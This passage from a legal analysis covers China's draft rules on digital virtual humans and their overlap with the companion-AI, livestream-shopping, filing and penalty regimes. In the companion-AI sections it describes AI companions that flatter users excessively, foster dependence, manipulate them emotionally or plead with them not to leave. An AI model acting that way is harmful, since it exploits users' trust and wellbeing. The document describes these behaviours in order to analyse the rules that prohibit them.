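GALA thinks the duty will probably apply throughout the figure's use, so fine print or a notice at the start of a video would not be enough. Huang goes further and says the label must be impossible to overlook. Retailers make virtual hosts as realistic, friendly and trustworthy as they can because this helps sales, but these qualities also make customers more likely to mistake the hosts for people. Huang thinks this is why regulators require, at a minimum, that people be able to recognise a virtual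 human.

Huang explains why a label is needed, but what counts as "prominent" remains open to dispute. The accounts of Article 13 give no minimum size, and a brand that wants its host to look human has an incentive to keep the notice small. The 5% rule in the 2025 standard is an obvious model for a minimum. Under Beijing's draft standard, the label's position, size and colour should be clear without spoiling the viewing, but the draft gives no figures.

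The term "display area" is also unclear when a stream cuts from the host to a close-up of the product while her voice continues, because no figure is on screen to label. The safest course is to leave the label up, since the duty applies throughout the service. Although three parties owe the same duty, one visible label should be enough, because it would give viewers what Article 13 requires.

Continuous labelling suits shopping better than drama. Since 1 September 2026, separate rules have required AI-made micro-dramas, series of very short episodes for phones, to display a notice prominently in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). 解 and colleagues think the draft covers AI actors. If they are right and the final text makes no exception for drama, an AI actor might need a "digital human" label in every scene, even though the micro-drama rules require only one notice per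 episode.

### Shopping streams already need a continuous notice

The draft would not be the first Chinese rule to require continuous labelling. In December 2025, the market regulator and the CAC issued measures for livestream shopping, *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 1 February 2026. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the measures include AI hosts for the first time and that the industry handles more than 4.5 trillion yuan (about $644 billion) of transactions a year.

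Article 37 of the livestream measures requires businesses that sell through figures generated by "AI and other technologies" to continuously remind consumers that the figures are generated. The duty falls on the business that runs the livestream room, and Article 2 extends it to anyone who operates a room on another's behalf, such as an agency.

For shopping streams, the draft would mainly specify the notice's wording and position and make the avatar's provider and the platform also responsible for it. It would make a bigger difference for virtual singers, bank assistants and hospital guides, which the livestream measures cover only when they sell in a livestream.

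中国之声 quotes the law professor Yu Xun, who lists continuous labelling among the draft's important new duties for users. Yu thinks these duties make users share responsibility for the technology rather than just consume it. The labelling duty is new in most industries, but a shop that sells through an AI host already has it.

### A two-hour stream and a 30-second clip

Suppose a kitchenware brand uses an AI host, an invented woman who answers viewers' questions, to sell pans in a two-hour Douyin livestream. The next day, the brand's agency posts a 30-second clip from the middle of the stream.

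If regulators treat the stream as an ordinary video, the 2025 standard works badly. The label in the opening picture could disappear after two seconds of a two-hour stream, and a shopper who joined an hour later would never see it. The notice that Article 4 requires near the player should help, although the standard sets no minimum time for it. Because this host answers questions, regulators could also treat the stream as an interactive screen, where the text must stay visible. The choice matters less under the livestream measures, which require a continuous notice either way.

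The clip is a new video and does not include the label shown at the start of the stream. It therefore needs its own label in its opening picture and its own metadata, and the agency must declare it as AI-generated when posting. If the editing software removes the metadata, Douyin will mark the clip as possibly AI-generated based on the declaration. Without a declaration, Douyin would have to detect the signs of AI itself.

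It is doubtful that the continuous notice required by the livestream measures would apply to the clip. Article 35 of those measures generally treats a promotional clip edited from a stream as a commercial advertisement, so advertising law applies. Article 37 covers livestream selling, and the agency could argue that a separately posted video no longer counts as that. Under the draft, the clip would have to show the words "数字人" for all 30 seconds in which the host appears, so the draft would change the requirements for the clip more than those for the stream.

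The table compares what each text requires for the stream and the clip.

| Text | On screen: stream | On screen: clip | In the file | From the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 deep synthesis provisions | Prominent label; wording, size and time left open | Same | A mark that doesn't interfere with use | No labelling duty for a site that only carries the content |
| 2023 generative AI measures | As in the 2022 provisions | Same | Same | None added |
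| 2025 measures and standard | AI label in the opening picture for at least 2 seconds, and a notice near the player | Same, from the clip's own opening | AIGC field in the metadata | Check, sort and label content; add its own details to the metadata |
| Livestream measures, in force since February 2026 | Continuous notice that the figure is generated | Unclear | No separate rule | Prevent the use of AI to deceive consumers |
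| Draft, Article 13 | "数字人" throughout in the figure's display area, plus the 2025 labels | Same | Nothing beyond the 2025 labels | Share the duty to keep the notice on screen |

Whether the "digital human" notice survives in clips depends on how the brand adds it. If Douyin lays it over the picture in its own app, a clip made from the brand's original recording will not contain it. If the avatar software draws it into the picture beside the host's face, it will usually remain in clips unless an editor crops or covers it. Article 10 of the 2025 measures already forbids maliciously removing the AI labels or providing tools and services for removing them. No similar ban for the "digital human" notice appears in the accounts of Article 13, so a company would be wise to combine the two labels.

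A viewer might also record the stream and post an unlabelled extract. The viewer must declare AI content under the 2025 measures but may not be a "service user" under the draft, because recording a stream does not clearly count as using the avatar service. In that case, the platform would be best placed to add the "digital human" notice.

### A live performer behind the avatar

Suppose a performer in a motion-capture suit plays the host, using her own voice and a 3D figure that an artist built by hand. As the two texts are worded, the avatar would need the "digital human" label because the draft includes human-driven figures. It would not need the "AI-generated" label, because Article 3 of the 2025 measures covers only content generated or synthesised with AI, and this stream contains none.

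The 2025 measures apply only to AI-generated content. A regulator could object that they refer back to Article 17 of the 2022 provisions, which includes the manipulation of posture, but that reference only determines which services need explicit labels. The draft's instruction to follow the national labelling rules does not widen their scope either, since it is most naturally read as applying those rules where they already apply.

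In a shopping stream, the performer may already need a notice. Article 37 of the livestream measures refers to figures generated by AI "and other technologies", which could include ordinary computer graphics. The label "digital human" would describe such a figure more accurately than "AI-generated", which would be wrong.

Many productions will combine a human performer with AI. If software changes the performer's voice into a synthetic one, the 2025 rules apply to the voice even though she controls every movement. A brand might also use a performer in the first hour and have a language model run the same figure in the second. The "digital human" notice would stay the same, but the AI label would have to appear when the model took over, although the standard normally requires it in the opening picture.

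The draft's "digital human" notice alone would not tell shoppers whether a performer controls the figure. Many would want to know, because a performer can hear a customer's complaint and choose to stop repeating a false claim. The AI label helps shoppers tell the difference, but only if they know that a figure marked just "digital human" may be controlled by a performer.

### Unlabelled files supplied on request

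Advertising agencies and film editors often need footage without visible labels, which can get in the way of editing. Article 9 of the 2025 measures lets a provider supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it. The provider must first set out the user's labelling duties and responsibilities in its agreement with the user, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

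This exception removes only the explicit label, so the metadata must still identify the file as AI-generated. In its note, the CAC adds that the user must declare the content and put an explicit label on it before making it public. Article 9 therefore changes only who adds the explicit label and when.

The exception probably survives under the draft while a file is still being edited. The draft covers services to the public and requires the notice in the area where the figure is displayed, which may not include an agency's editing screen. It also requires companies to follow the national labelling rules, including Article 9. However, Article 13 applies "from the start" of the service, and Huang's account mentions no exception. A strict regulator could argue that the vendor's service starts when the agency first opens the avatar.

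Even on the more generous reading, the vendor would lose some protection. Under the 2025 measures, it can point to its agreement and its records if the agency publishes the footage without a label. Under the draft, the vendor would have to give the public a continuous notice, whatever its contract with the agency said. If the two texts conflicted, the draft, once adopted, would prevail because it would be a departmental rule, which outranks a normative document like the 2025 measures.

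The drafters could settle this in the final text by allowing files without the notice for editing and requiring the notice from first publication. They should also specify whether a vendor that has followed Article 9 is responsible when its customer leaves the notice off. Until then, a cautious vendor could supply a version with the notice for publication and one without it for editing, and refuse to publish the version without the notice through its own system.

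### Enforcement and what viewers notice

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified that year because of the labelling requirements and new industry-specific rules. This fits the timing, since 2026 is the first full year of the 2025 measures. The report does not show how often companies leave labels off, or how many of them regulators catch.

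The livestream measures may also keep many labelling failures out of public view. Under Article 59, the market regulator first orders the business to correct the problem, and fines it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) only if it refuses or the case is serious.

GALA and Huang explain what the law is likely to require, but neither cites a test of whether viewers notice or understand the labels. A continuous label should reach more people than one that lasts two seconds, because shoppers join streams at different times. But a small label that never changes could become as easy to ignore as a television channel's logo. Douyin could test this by showing groups of viewers the same stream with different labels, then asking them who or what they thought had been talking to them.

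## Prohibited uses and the overlap with the rules on AI companions

In addition to requiring labels, the draft bans certain content and uses, because a correctly labelled avatar can still promote a fake cure or keep a teenager talking all night. Most of these bans repeat existing law. The newer ones would stop people from using avatars to get past identity checks and companies from offering virtual partners to minors. The companion-AI measures, which already bind providers, also include the rule on virtual partners.

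### Content that is already illegal

The draft would prohibit content that endangers national security, incites subversion, promotes terrorism or extremism, or violates "core socialist values", according to Digital Policy Alert. The list also includes obscenity, gambling, violence and content that infringes other people's rights. Chinese internet rules have contained similar lists since 2000, when the State Council issued the Internet Information Services Measures.

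| Content | 2022 deep synthesis provisions | 2023 generative AI measures | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to national security | Article 6 | Article 4 | Banned |
| Terrorism, obscenity, violence | General ban on illegal information | Named in Article 4 | Banned |
| Gambling | General ban on illegal information | General ban on illegal content | Banned |
| Rumours and false information | Ban on fake news; providers must have a way to correct rumours | Ban on false and harmful information | Not named by Digital Policy Alert, but false promotion is banned |
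| Insult and defamation | Ban on infringing others' rights | Ban on infringing reputation and honour | Article 7 bans infringing reputation and honour |

The draft would mainly extend these bans to avatars made without AI. It would not make the bans more precise. For example, "core socialist values" is an official list of virtues such as patriotism, harmony and honesty, so someone writing for a satirical virtual host could not easily tell in advance which jokes break the rule.

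### Content that companies must resist

The draft sets a weaker duty for content that is unpleasant but not necessarily illegal. Providers and users would have to take measures against sexual innuendo, bloodshed, horror, cruelty and incitement to discrimination. Huang uses the phrase "防范和抵制" ("prevent and resist"), which the CAC's 2020 rules on online content also use for "bad", as opposed to illegal, information.

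If a bloody scene appears while a virtual host presents a horror game, the company would breach its duty under the draft only if it had no reasonable system of filters and reviewers. If the host spread pornography, the content would be illegal however good the filters were.

The boundary is not always clear, since a fight scene may contain both violence, which is prohibited, and bloodshed, which is only to be resisted. Huang also writes that virtual humans may not be used to spread "illegal and bad information", which makes the weaker duty to resist sound like a ban. Digital Policy Alert separates that duty from the ban, which fits the 2020 rules better.

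### Sales tactics and regulated professions

Huang lists false promotion, malicious inducement to buy and telecom fraud among the activities the draft prohibits. All three were already illegal, as Mondaq's article notes of false promotion and improper inducement.

"Inducement" needs a limit, because every sales host tries to persuade people to buy. Huang's word "malicious" suggests that ordinary persuasion is allowed. It would be easier to condemn a false countdown, an invented shortage, or an avatar that falsely claims it will lose its job unless viewers buy. Regulators can already act against such tricks under the laws on advertising, pricing and unfair competition.

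Existing rules for specific sectors also still apply. China's 2022 trial rules on online medical care, for example, forbid AI software from replacing doctors in treating patients. A hospital's virtual nurse can direct someone to the right department but cannot diagnose their illness. An avatar tutor would likewise have to follow the rules on private education.

Chen warns about avatars that exceed these limits by giving treatment advice or recommending shares. The Advertising Law adds limits based on the audience. Article 40, reproduced in the lawyer 金京鎮's collection of Chinese AI rules, *中国政府のAI規制* (2026), bars advertisements for medicines, health foods, cosmetics and alcohol from mass media aimed at minors. A virtual presenter on a children's channel therefore could not advertise face cream, even if every claim about it were true.

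### Getting past identity checks

The draft would ban using virtual humans to bypass identity verification, GDN Online reported. Many banks and apps ask customers to look into a camera and blink or turn their heads to show that a live person is present. An avatar with a stolen face can follow those instructions if someone controls it in real time, and a cloned voice can impersonate a customer over the telephone.

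Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 中国之声 that the draft covers getting past face and voice recognition and registering accounts that break the rules. Existing laws punish fraud and the misuse of personal data, and the person copied may also have a claim over their likeness. The draft would also prohibit bypassing the recognition systems, so the CAC could act before anyone lost money.

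This ban is probably more useful against suppliers of such tools than against organised fraudsters, who already risk prison. A fresh identity check, one of the remedies in Article 15, is weak here because the suspect's avatar may pass it too, so restricting the account would be safer.

The final text should also protect legitimate security tests. A bank might hire specialists to attack its own face-recognition system with avatars, and a ban with no exception would make that work legally uncertain.

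### Minors and addiction in the draft

The draft would ban offering minors a virtual relative, partner or similar intimate relationship. 中国之声 reports that the draft would also ban offering minors virtual human services that induce them to overspend or adopt a religion. Tong Lihua, who directs a legal aid centre for young people in Beijing, told the broadcaster that regulation was urgent, and cited cases abroad in which minors had become absorbed in relationships with virtual partners and killed themselves.

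The draft would also forbid offering minors virtual human services containing material that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, offend public morals, develop extreme emotions or acquire bad habits. This wording closely follows the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, in force since 2024, but those regulations generally require a prominent warning before such material appears.

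A ban is a large step for material that only "might" have an effect. Read literally, it could cover a virtual athlete who demonstrates skateboard tricks. Warnings suit such borderline material better, and the CAC could reserve the ban for services that actively encourage dangerous acts.

The duty to prevent addiction is also broad. Article 15 requires all providers and service users to set up anti-addiction prompts, whatever the virtual human does. These prompts make sense for a virtual idol who chats with fans every evening, but little sense for an avatar that explains how to renew a passport. The final text could limit the duty to services that people might use compulsively.

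### What the companion-AI measures require

The CAC published its draft of the companion-AI measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covered any product that imitated human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people. 贾 and 龙 warned in their commentary that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition, since polite customer service can also sound caring.

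Commentary on this proposal does not automatically apply to virtual humans. For example, Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) discusses AI companions, personalised assistants and chatbots under the December text, and is dated 1 April, two days before the CAC published the virtual human draft.

The final measures, which the CAC and four other bodies published on 10 April, apply only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as these involve no sustained emotional interaction.

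段 and colleagues see duration as the decisive difference between a single customer-service conversation and long-term companionship. Some products are still hard to classify under this test. For example, a language tutor that remembers a pupil's worries and comforts her every evening is an educational product that also provides sustained emotional support.

The law firms also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign apps. Latham & Watkins thinks the final measures probably do not cover offshore providers because, unlike the 2023 generative AI measures, they do not mention such providers. 贾 and 龙 had read the December draft more broadly, so it is also uncertain whether the similarly worded virtual human draft covers foreign apps.

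#### Harmful content and emotional manipulation

Xinhua lists six main groups of banned activity. Three cover content that threatens the state, content that encourages self-harm or abuses the user, and content that extracts secrets or personal information. A fourth protects minors from material that may harm them. The other two concern the user's relationship with the companion. Providers may not flatter users excessively or make them so dependent that their real relationships suffer, and they may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions.

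Flattery is hard to regulate because the harm may appear only over many conversations. There is nothing wrong with a companion praising a user's poem, but if it tells her every night that her friends do not understand her and only it does, the pattern is dangerous even though no single sentence is illegal. A filter that checks one message at a time will therefore miss much of what the measures prohibit.

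Chen Liang, a law dean at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Xinhua that the measures would move companies away from maximizing immersion and user loyalty towards healthier interaction. Many companies have a commercial reason to resist this because they earn more when people stay longer. The measures therefore also forbid providers from designing services to replace real social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction.

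#### Reminders, leaving and emergencies

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, Article 18 requires a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated. It also requires a reminder of time spent after every two hours of continuous use, which Latham & Watkins present as part of the rule on dependent users. Showing the reminder to everybody would be simpler, because the provider would not have to decide first who is dependent.

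Duan and colleagues expect users to be much less likely to become dependent once they clearly know they are talking to a machine. They give no evidence for this, and most people who download a companion app already know it is a machine. Telling users this is more likely to prevent deception than dependence.

Article 19 requires an easy way to leave, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. When the user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep them talking. A companion that replies "Don't go, I'll be lonely" would clearly conflict with this rule.

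Under the measures, if a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must also generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life or a large amount of their property is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. For this to work, providers have to collect an emergency contact in advance, so an adult user must trust the company with someone else's details as well as their own.

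#### Training on private conversations

People tell AI companions about their health, sex lives and family arguments, and this material is valuable for training new models. According to Latham & Watkins, Article 16 requires a provider to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information in these conversations, unless a statute or State Council regulation provides otherwise. The provider must also let users copy and delete their chat history.

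段 and colleagues describe a broader duty to get separate consent for any training of companion models on users' data. They think companies that train by default and let users opt out may have to change their systems. Latham & Watkins' narrower account follows the measures article by article and is the safer guide to their wording.

The difference may be small in practice, because conversations can mix ordinary remarks, such as liking noodles, with sensitive ones, such as avoiding noodles because of diabetes. Separating the two across millions of conversations is difficult, so a cautious provider would ask for separate consent before training on any conversations.

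#### Who counts as vulnerable

The measures give special protection to minors and older people. Services for older people must guide them on healthy use, show prominent safety warnings and answer their requests for help promptly. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 criticise sorting users by age as too simple and propose considering their mental condition as well. A severely depressed man of 35 may need more protection than a healthy woman of 70.

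Their proposal is sensible, but it would require companies to find out which users are depressed, by collecting health data or inferring illness from private conversations. Either could harm the people the rule is meant to help. Basing extra safeguards on behavior, such as talking to a companion through several nights in a row, would be less intrusive than labeling users as depressed.

董 and 汪 also want a clearer definition of the service that combines a general test with a list of examples. They want direct and indirect providers to have different duties. A company that runs a companion app knows its users, but a company that only supplies the underlying model may have no contact with them.

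### Interaction and identity

段 and colleagues write that the companion-AI measures mainly deal with how an algorithm interacts with people, while the virtual human draft mainly deals with whose identity the algorithm takes on and whether users might mistake it for a specific person. Either problem can occur without the other, since a text-only companion can manipulate someone without looking like anyone, and a virtual newsreader with a stolen face can deceive viewers without forming a relationship with them.

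The distinction helps identify risks, but it does not mark the legal boundary, since the draft also covers invented faces. The draft's ban on virtual partners for minors and its anti-addiction duty do not concern identity. Article 18 also sets rules for companion services that use digital virtual humans.

An avatar of a dead parent raises both concerns, because it imitates a specific person and the family may talk to it for years. The draft's Article 7 would let close relatives exercise rights over the dead person's data for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless that person had arranged otherwise. It does not require the family's permission in advance, contrary to one news report.

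The companion-AI measures would bar a provider from offering a dead man's avatar to his 15-year-old daughter as a virtual father. The avatar might comfort a child who has lost a parent, or it might make the death harder to accept. The ban prevents that harm but also rules out the possible comfort, and Latham & Watkins describes no exception for use under a therapist's supervision.

### A companion app used by a 16-year-old

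Suppose a 16-year-old girl downloads an app with a virtual companion that has the realistic face of a young man. It remembers her exams, comforts her after arguments and calls itself her boyfriend. The companion-AI measures apply because the emotional interaction is sustained. The provider may not offer her a virtual boyfriend, even with her parents' consent.

The provider could offer her a different character, such as a friendly, non-romantic study partner. At 16 she does not need a guardian's consent, which the measures require only for users under 14. But she must use the app's minor mode, with time limits and reminders of reality. Her parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of her use, block characters and limit spending.

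These controls could protect her from large bills and from characters that become sexual. They could also discourage her from telling a character about problems at home, since her parents may see a summary of the conversation. A provider could reduce this danger by showing parents how long she used the app and warning them about serious risks, without describing ordinary conversations.

Protections for minors depend on knowing a user's age. The measures require providers to identify minors, but a teenager may claim to be 20 or use an older cousin's account. Strict checks would catch more minors, but adults would also have to provide identity documents or face scans.

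It is also unclear what counts as an intimate relationship. The boyfriend character should still count if he is renamed a "best friend" but still says he loves her and becomes jealous of her classmates. A supportive older character whom she calls "big brother" is harder to judge, because the term can mean a relative or a friendly older boy.

If the draft were in force, it would also apply to the app because the app shows the man's face. The draft would repeat the ban on virtual partners and require the on-screen label. If the man looked like a famous singer, the provider would also need the singer's consent. Removing the face would take the app outside the draft, but the virtual boyfriend would still be illegal under the companion-AI measures.

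The draft would add more to the companion-AI measures where a person controls the figure. For example, those measures may not cover a performer who uses a motion-capture avatar to act as a paid "virtual boyfriend" for teenage fans, because they apply only to services that use AI to simulate a person. The draft's rule on intimate relationships would ban this, since the draft includes human-driven figures. This is the clearest gap the rule would fill.

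### A shop assistant avatar

Suppose a cosmetics shop puts a virtual assistant with an invented face on its website to explain products and process returns. The companion-AI measures exclude the assistant because it provides customer service without sustained emotional interaction. The virtual human draft would cover it, as would the existing rules on advertising and consumer protection.

The shop then updates the assistant to bring customers back. It now remembers a customer's divorce, asks her each evening how she is coping and recommends a new perfume to cheer her up. The shop may still call this customer service, but the exclusion would no longer protect it because the service now involves sustained emotional interaction. Using the customer's loneliness to sell perfume could also break the ban on emotional manipulation.

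The risk comes from memory, repeated contact and a design that makes the customer want the relationship to continue, rather than from a single kind remark. Huang advises retailers against using excessive emotional design to keep people using a service or spending money, and against making it hard for them to leave. A shop could limit the assistant's memory to sizes, allergies and past orders, and have it end the conversation once the question is answered.

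### Where the two texts duplicate each other

An AI companion with a human face would be subject to both sets of rules if the draft took effect. The two sets often require the same thing, though one is sometimes stricter.

| Subject | Companion-AI measures | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Banned | Banned, including for human-driven figures |
| Addiction | No design that causes addiction; reminders, including every two hours | Anti-addiction prompts; no interval given in Article 15 |
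| Leaving the service | Must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user | May not trick or excessively induce the user to stay |
| Suicide and self-harm | Must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Encourages intervention and professional help |
| Sensitive personal data | Separate consent to train on users' conversations | Separate consent to model a real person |

The data rules for AI companions protect the person who talks to the companion, while those in the draft on digital virtual humans protect the person whose face or voice it uses. Both apply unless a statute or State Council regulation provides otherwise.

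The most important mismatch is in the rules on suicide, where the draft encourages companies to help and the rules on AI companions require it. The requirement should still apply, because encouraging help does not excuse companies from a separate duty to provide it. But a provider might argue that the draft reduced the duty to a recommendation because it is later and more specific to visible companions, and a rule about saving lives should not leave room for that argument.

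Timing probably explains some of the duplication. The CAC published the virtual human draft a week before the companion-AI measures became final, so the draft could not rely on their final wording. The final virtual human rules could now replace most of Article 18 with a sentence requiring virtual companions to follow the companion-AI measures, and keep the ban on virtual partners for human-driven figures, which those measures do not cover.

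## Filing, security assessment, daily operation and fines

The companion-AI measures and the draft also share most of their enforcement system. Both use a filing procedure that the CAC wrote for recommendation algorithms, call for security assessments, and set the same fines.

### How algorithm filing works

Article 21 of the draft uses the procedure from the 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions. According to CTILS and Huang, the article would apply to providers and technical supporters whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

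Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, provide an English text of the algorithm provisions. Articles 24 to 26 set out these steps:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company submits its details through the CAC's online filing system. They include the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report.
2. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to record the filing, issue a number and publish it. If they are incomplete, the office must explain its refusal within the same period.
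3. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
4. If the filed details change, the company updates them within ten working days.
5. If the service closes, the company cancels the filing within 20 working days and makes proper arrangements for winding it down.

A guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a signed commitment, a description of how the company manages algorithm security, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. The self-assessment is the most demanding because the company has to explain what its algorithm does, what could go wrong and how it limits the risk.

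Filing is formally a record rather than a licence, since a company can start its service first and file afterwards. The difference is smaller in practice because app stores must check the filings of deep synthesis apps, so an avatar app without a filing number might not reach customers.

In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), the legal researcher Liu Tianlong (刘田龙) says the legal nature of filing is disputed and argues that it should count as an administrative fact, meaning a record that does not itself grant or remove rights. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences, so if filing worked as a licence, the CAC would need a higher-ranking law to authorise it. Liu also wants clearer limits on what companies must submit and better rules on what the authorities publish.

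### Who can shape opinion or mobilise people

The filing duty applies to a much wider range of services than those with political influence. The official definition comes from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessment, and *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by the Guantao lawyers 王渝伟 and 杨欣如, quotes its two parts. The first part lists services such as forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). The second covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take a particular action.

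The Guantao lawyers advise companies to read the test broadly, because any service that provides information to the public might meet it. Huang likewise writes that local CAC offices apply it loosely. On this reading, a bakery's avatar that announces opening hours in a mini-program could need a filing, even though it is unlikely to mobilise anyone. The broad reading is simple for cautious companies to follow, but it leaves the test barely able to separate high-risk services from harmless ones.

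A brand that puts an avatar on its own website or app cannot rely on a platform's registrations. Huang advises such a brand to check its website registration, its algorithm filing and its registration under the national cybersecurity grading scheme. If the brand also lets the public make and publish avatars there, it may need a telecommunications licence.

The basic registration could become stricter. Article 8 of the CAC's July 2026 revision of the Internet Information Services Measures would require approval from the telecommunications regulator for every internet information service. Under Article 11, a service in a field such as education, religion or finance would first need any permit its sector requires.

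Article 21 is hard to apply to avatars made without AI. Providers must state the type of algorithm on the filing form, and the 2022 algorithm provisions list five: generation and synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking, search and filtering, and scheduling. A hand-built 3D singer whose movements come from a performer's sensors may use none of them, even if she livestreams to a million fans. The provider could argue that it has nothing to file. Limiting Article 21 to services that use one of these algorithms would remove the doubt.

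### Model filing and registration

Companies often confuse algorithm filing with China's separate procedure for generative AI models. The Guangzhou guide distinguishes two forms of this procedure. A company that launches its own large model for the public submits a model filing to the provincial CAC office, which forwards it to the national CAC. The national CAC publishes the filing number on its website. A company that connects its service to someone else's filed model, for instance through a programming interface, only has to register the service.

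An avatar company may have to go through both procedures. It would file the algorithm that animates the face. It would also file the language model that answers viewers if it trained that model itself, or register if it rents the model from a supplier that has already filed. The guide describes model filing mainly in terms of language models, but the 2023 measures also cover images and video, so a company whose own model produces only talking faces should ask its local office which procedure applies.

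### When a security assessment is due

A security assessment examines a whole service and its safeguards, while algorithm filing focuses on the algorithm. Under the 2018 rules, a company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It must submit the report before launching a new service, or within 30 working days of a later trigger, such as a sharp rise in users.

| Text | What triggers an assessment | User threshold |
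|---|---|---|
| 2022 deep synthesis provisions | A new product, application or function that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Article 20); tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric features (Article 15) | None |
| 2023 generative AI measures | A generative AI service that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) | None |
| Companion-AI measures | Launch or a new companion function; major change caused by new technology; user numbers; a possible risk to national security or the public interest (Article 22) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
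| The draft | A service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | None reported |

The draft's assessment requirement would change little for AI avatars. Most companies that sell these avatars offer tools for generating or editing faces and voices, so Article 15 of the 2022 provisions already requires an assessment, whether or not the service can mobilise the public. Digital Watch reports that assessments under the draft would follow existing national rules, and GALA calls them mandatory. The requirement would mainly affect providers of influential avatars made without AI.

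The companion-AI measures require small services to carry out security assessments too. Reaching a user threshold is only one of several events that each trigger an assessment, as the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows. A start-up must assess its companion app at launch, when it has no users, and again when it reaches either user threshold. The provincial CAC office can also demand an assessment at any time.

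The companion-AI measures also list what the assessment must examine, including training data, how the service recognises users in crisis, how long people use it, their ages, the protection of children and older people, and the handling of complaints. GALA and Digital Watch report no similar list for the draft. An assessment of a virtual human should cover different points, such as whether the person it copies has consented and whether someone could use it to pass an identity check. A virtual companion would need both kinds of assessment, and the CAC could reduce the provider's work by accepting a single report for both.

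### Daily operation

Articles 15, 16 and 20 contain most of the draft's daily duties, such as monitoring risks, planning for emergencies, keeping logs and handling complaints. Companies would have to combine automated checks with human review to find risks.

An avatar company that serves 3,000 shops can't have someone watch every stream, so software has to find the suspicious ones. If the software flags an avatar in a white coat that promises to cure diabetes, a human reviewer has to judge whether the speech is a sales pitch or a scene from a comedy. Digital Policy Alert lists four measures the company can take once it confirms that a customer is breaking the law: check the customer's identity again, issue a warning, restrict functions or end the service.

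If the company discovers a "significant risk", it would have to stop the service, deregister the virtual human and eliminate the effects. This last duty is vague, because the company can close the virtual human's account but can't delete clips that other people have posted on Douyin. It could reasonably be expected to notify the platforms and publish a correction. The companion-AI measures are milder. They require a provider that finds a major risk to restrict functions or stop serving the user, and to keep records.

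The CAC's draft law against online violence, *中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）* (2026), describes such monitoring in more detail. It uses the same combination of AI, big data and human review, and Article 13 would also require companies to build libraries of typical cases and models that warn of abuse. Companies could carry out the fresh identity check through the national online identity service, which compares a user with official records. This should be harder to fool with a stolen face than a check that asks the user to blink at a camera.

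This proposal would become a statute if the legislature adopted it, and would then outrank the virtual human rules. A video site that also offers avatar tools would probably run one monitoring system for both. The online violence text also requires a site that finds a risk of AI-generated abuse to trace the source and report it to the authorities. Accounts of the virtual human draft mention no such reporting duty.

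The logs are useful mainly after something goes wrong, when they can show who wrote the script and who was controlling the figure. None of the law firms mentions a retention period in the draft. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, which is a sensible minimum for companies to plan around.

The accounts of the draft also describe inspections in less detail than the companion-AI measures do. Under those measures, CAC offices check the filing documents every year, and provincial offices also review the assessment reports. They can order a new assessment, visit the company and, if they find a serious risk, summon its legal representative for a formal talk. The virtual human rules could work similarly, but Huang describes only a duty to help with inspections.

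### The fines in Article 24

The CAC would first issue a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem by a deadline. CTILS reports that the regulator would suspend services and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) only if the company refused to comply or the case was serious. The fine would rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and caused actual harm.

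The higher range of fines would apply if the figure in the white coat told viewers to stop taking insulin and one of them ended up in hospital. If the company stopped the stream before anyone followed the advice, it would face the lower range at most, however dangerous the advice was.

| Text | Fines of its own | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions | 10,000–100,000 yuan | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, suspension of updates |
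| 2022 deep synthesis provisions | None | Penalties under statutes and State Council regulations, heavier if the consequences are serious |
| 2023 generative AI measures | None | Penalties under higher law; otherwise a warning, public criticism, order to correct or suspension |
| Companion-AI measures | 10,000–100,000 yuan; 100,000–200,000 if life or health is harmed | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, suspension |
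| The draft | Same as the companion-AI measures | Same |

The CAC's first draft of the 2023 measures would have fined companies 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, in *Translation*), but the final text dropped the fine. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), by a law professor at Kobe University, describes a sharp turn between the two versions, from strict control towards more room for innovation. The virtual human fines seem more likely to survive, since the CAC kept the same amounts in the final companion-AI measures.

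#### Why the amounts are so low

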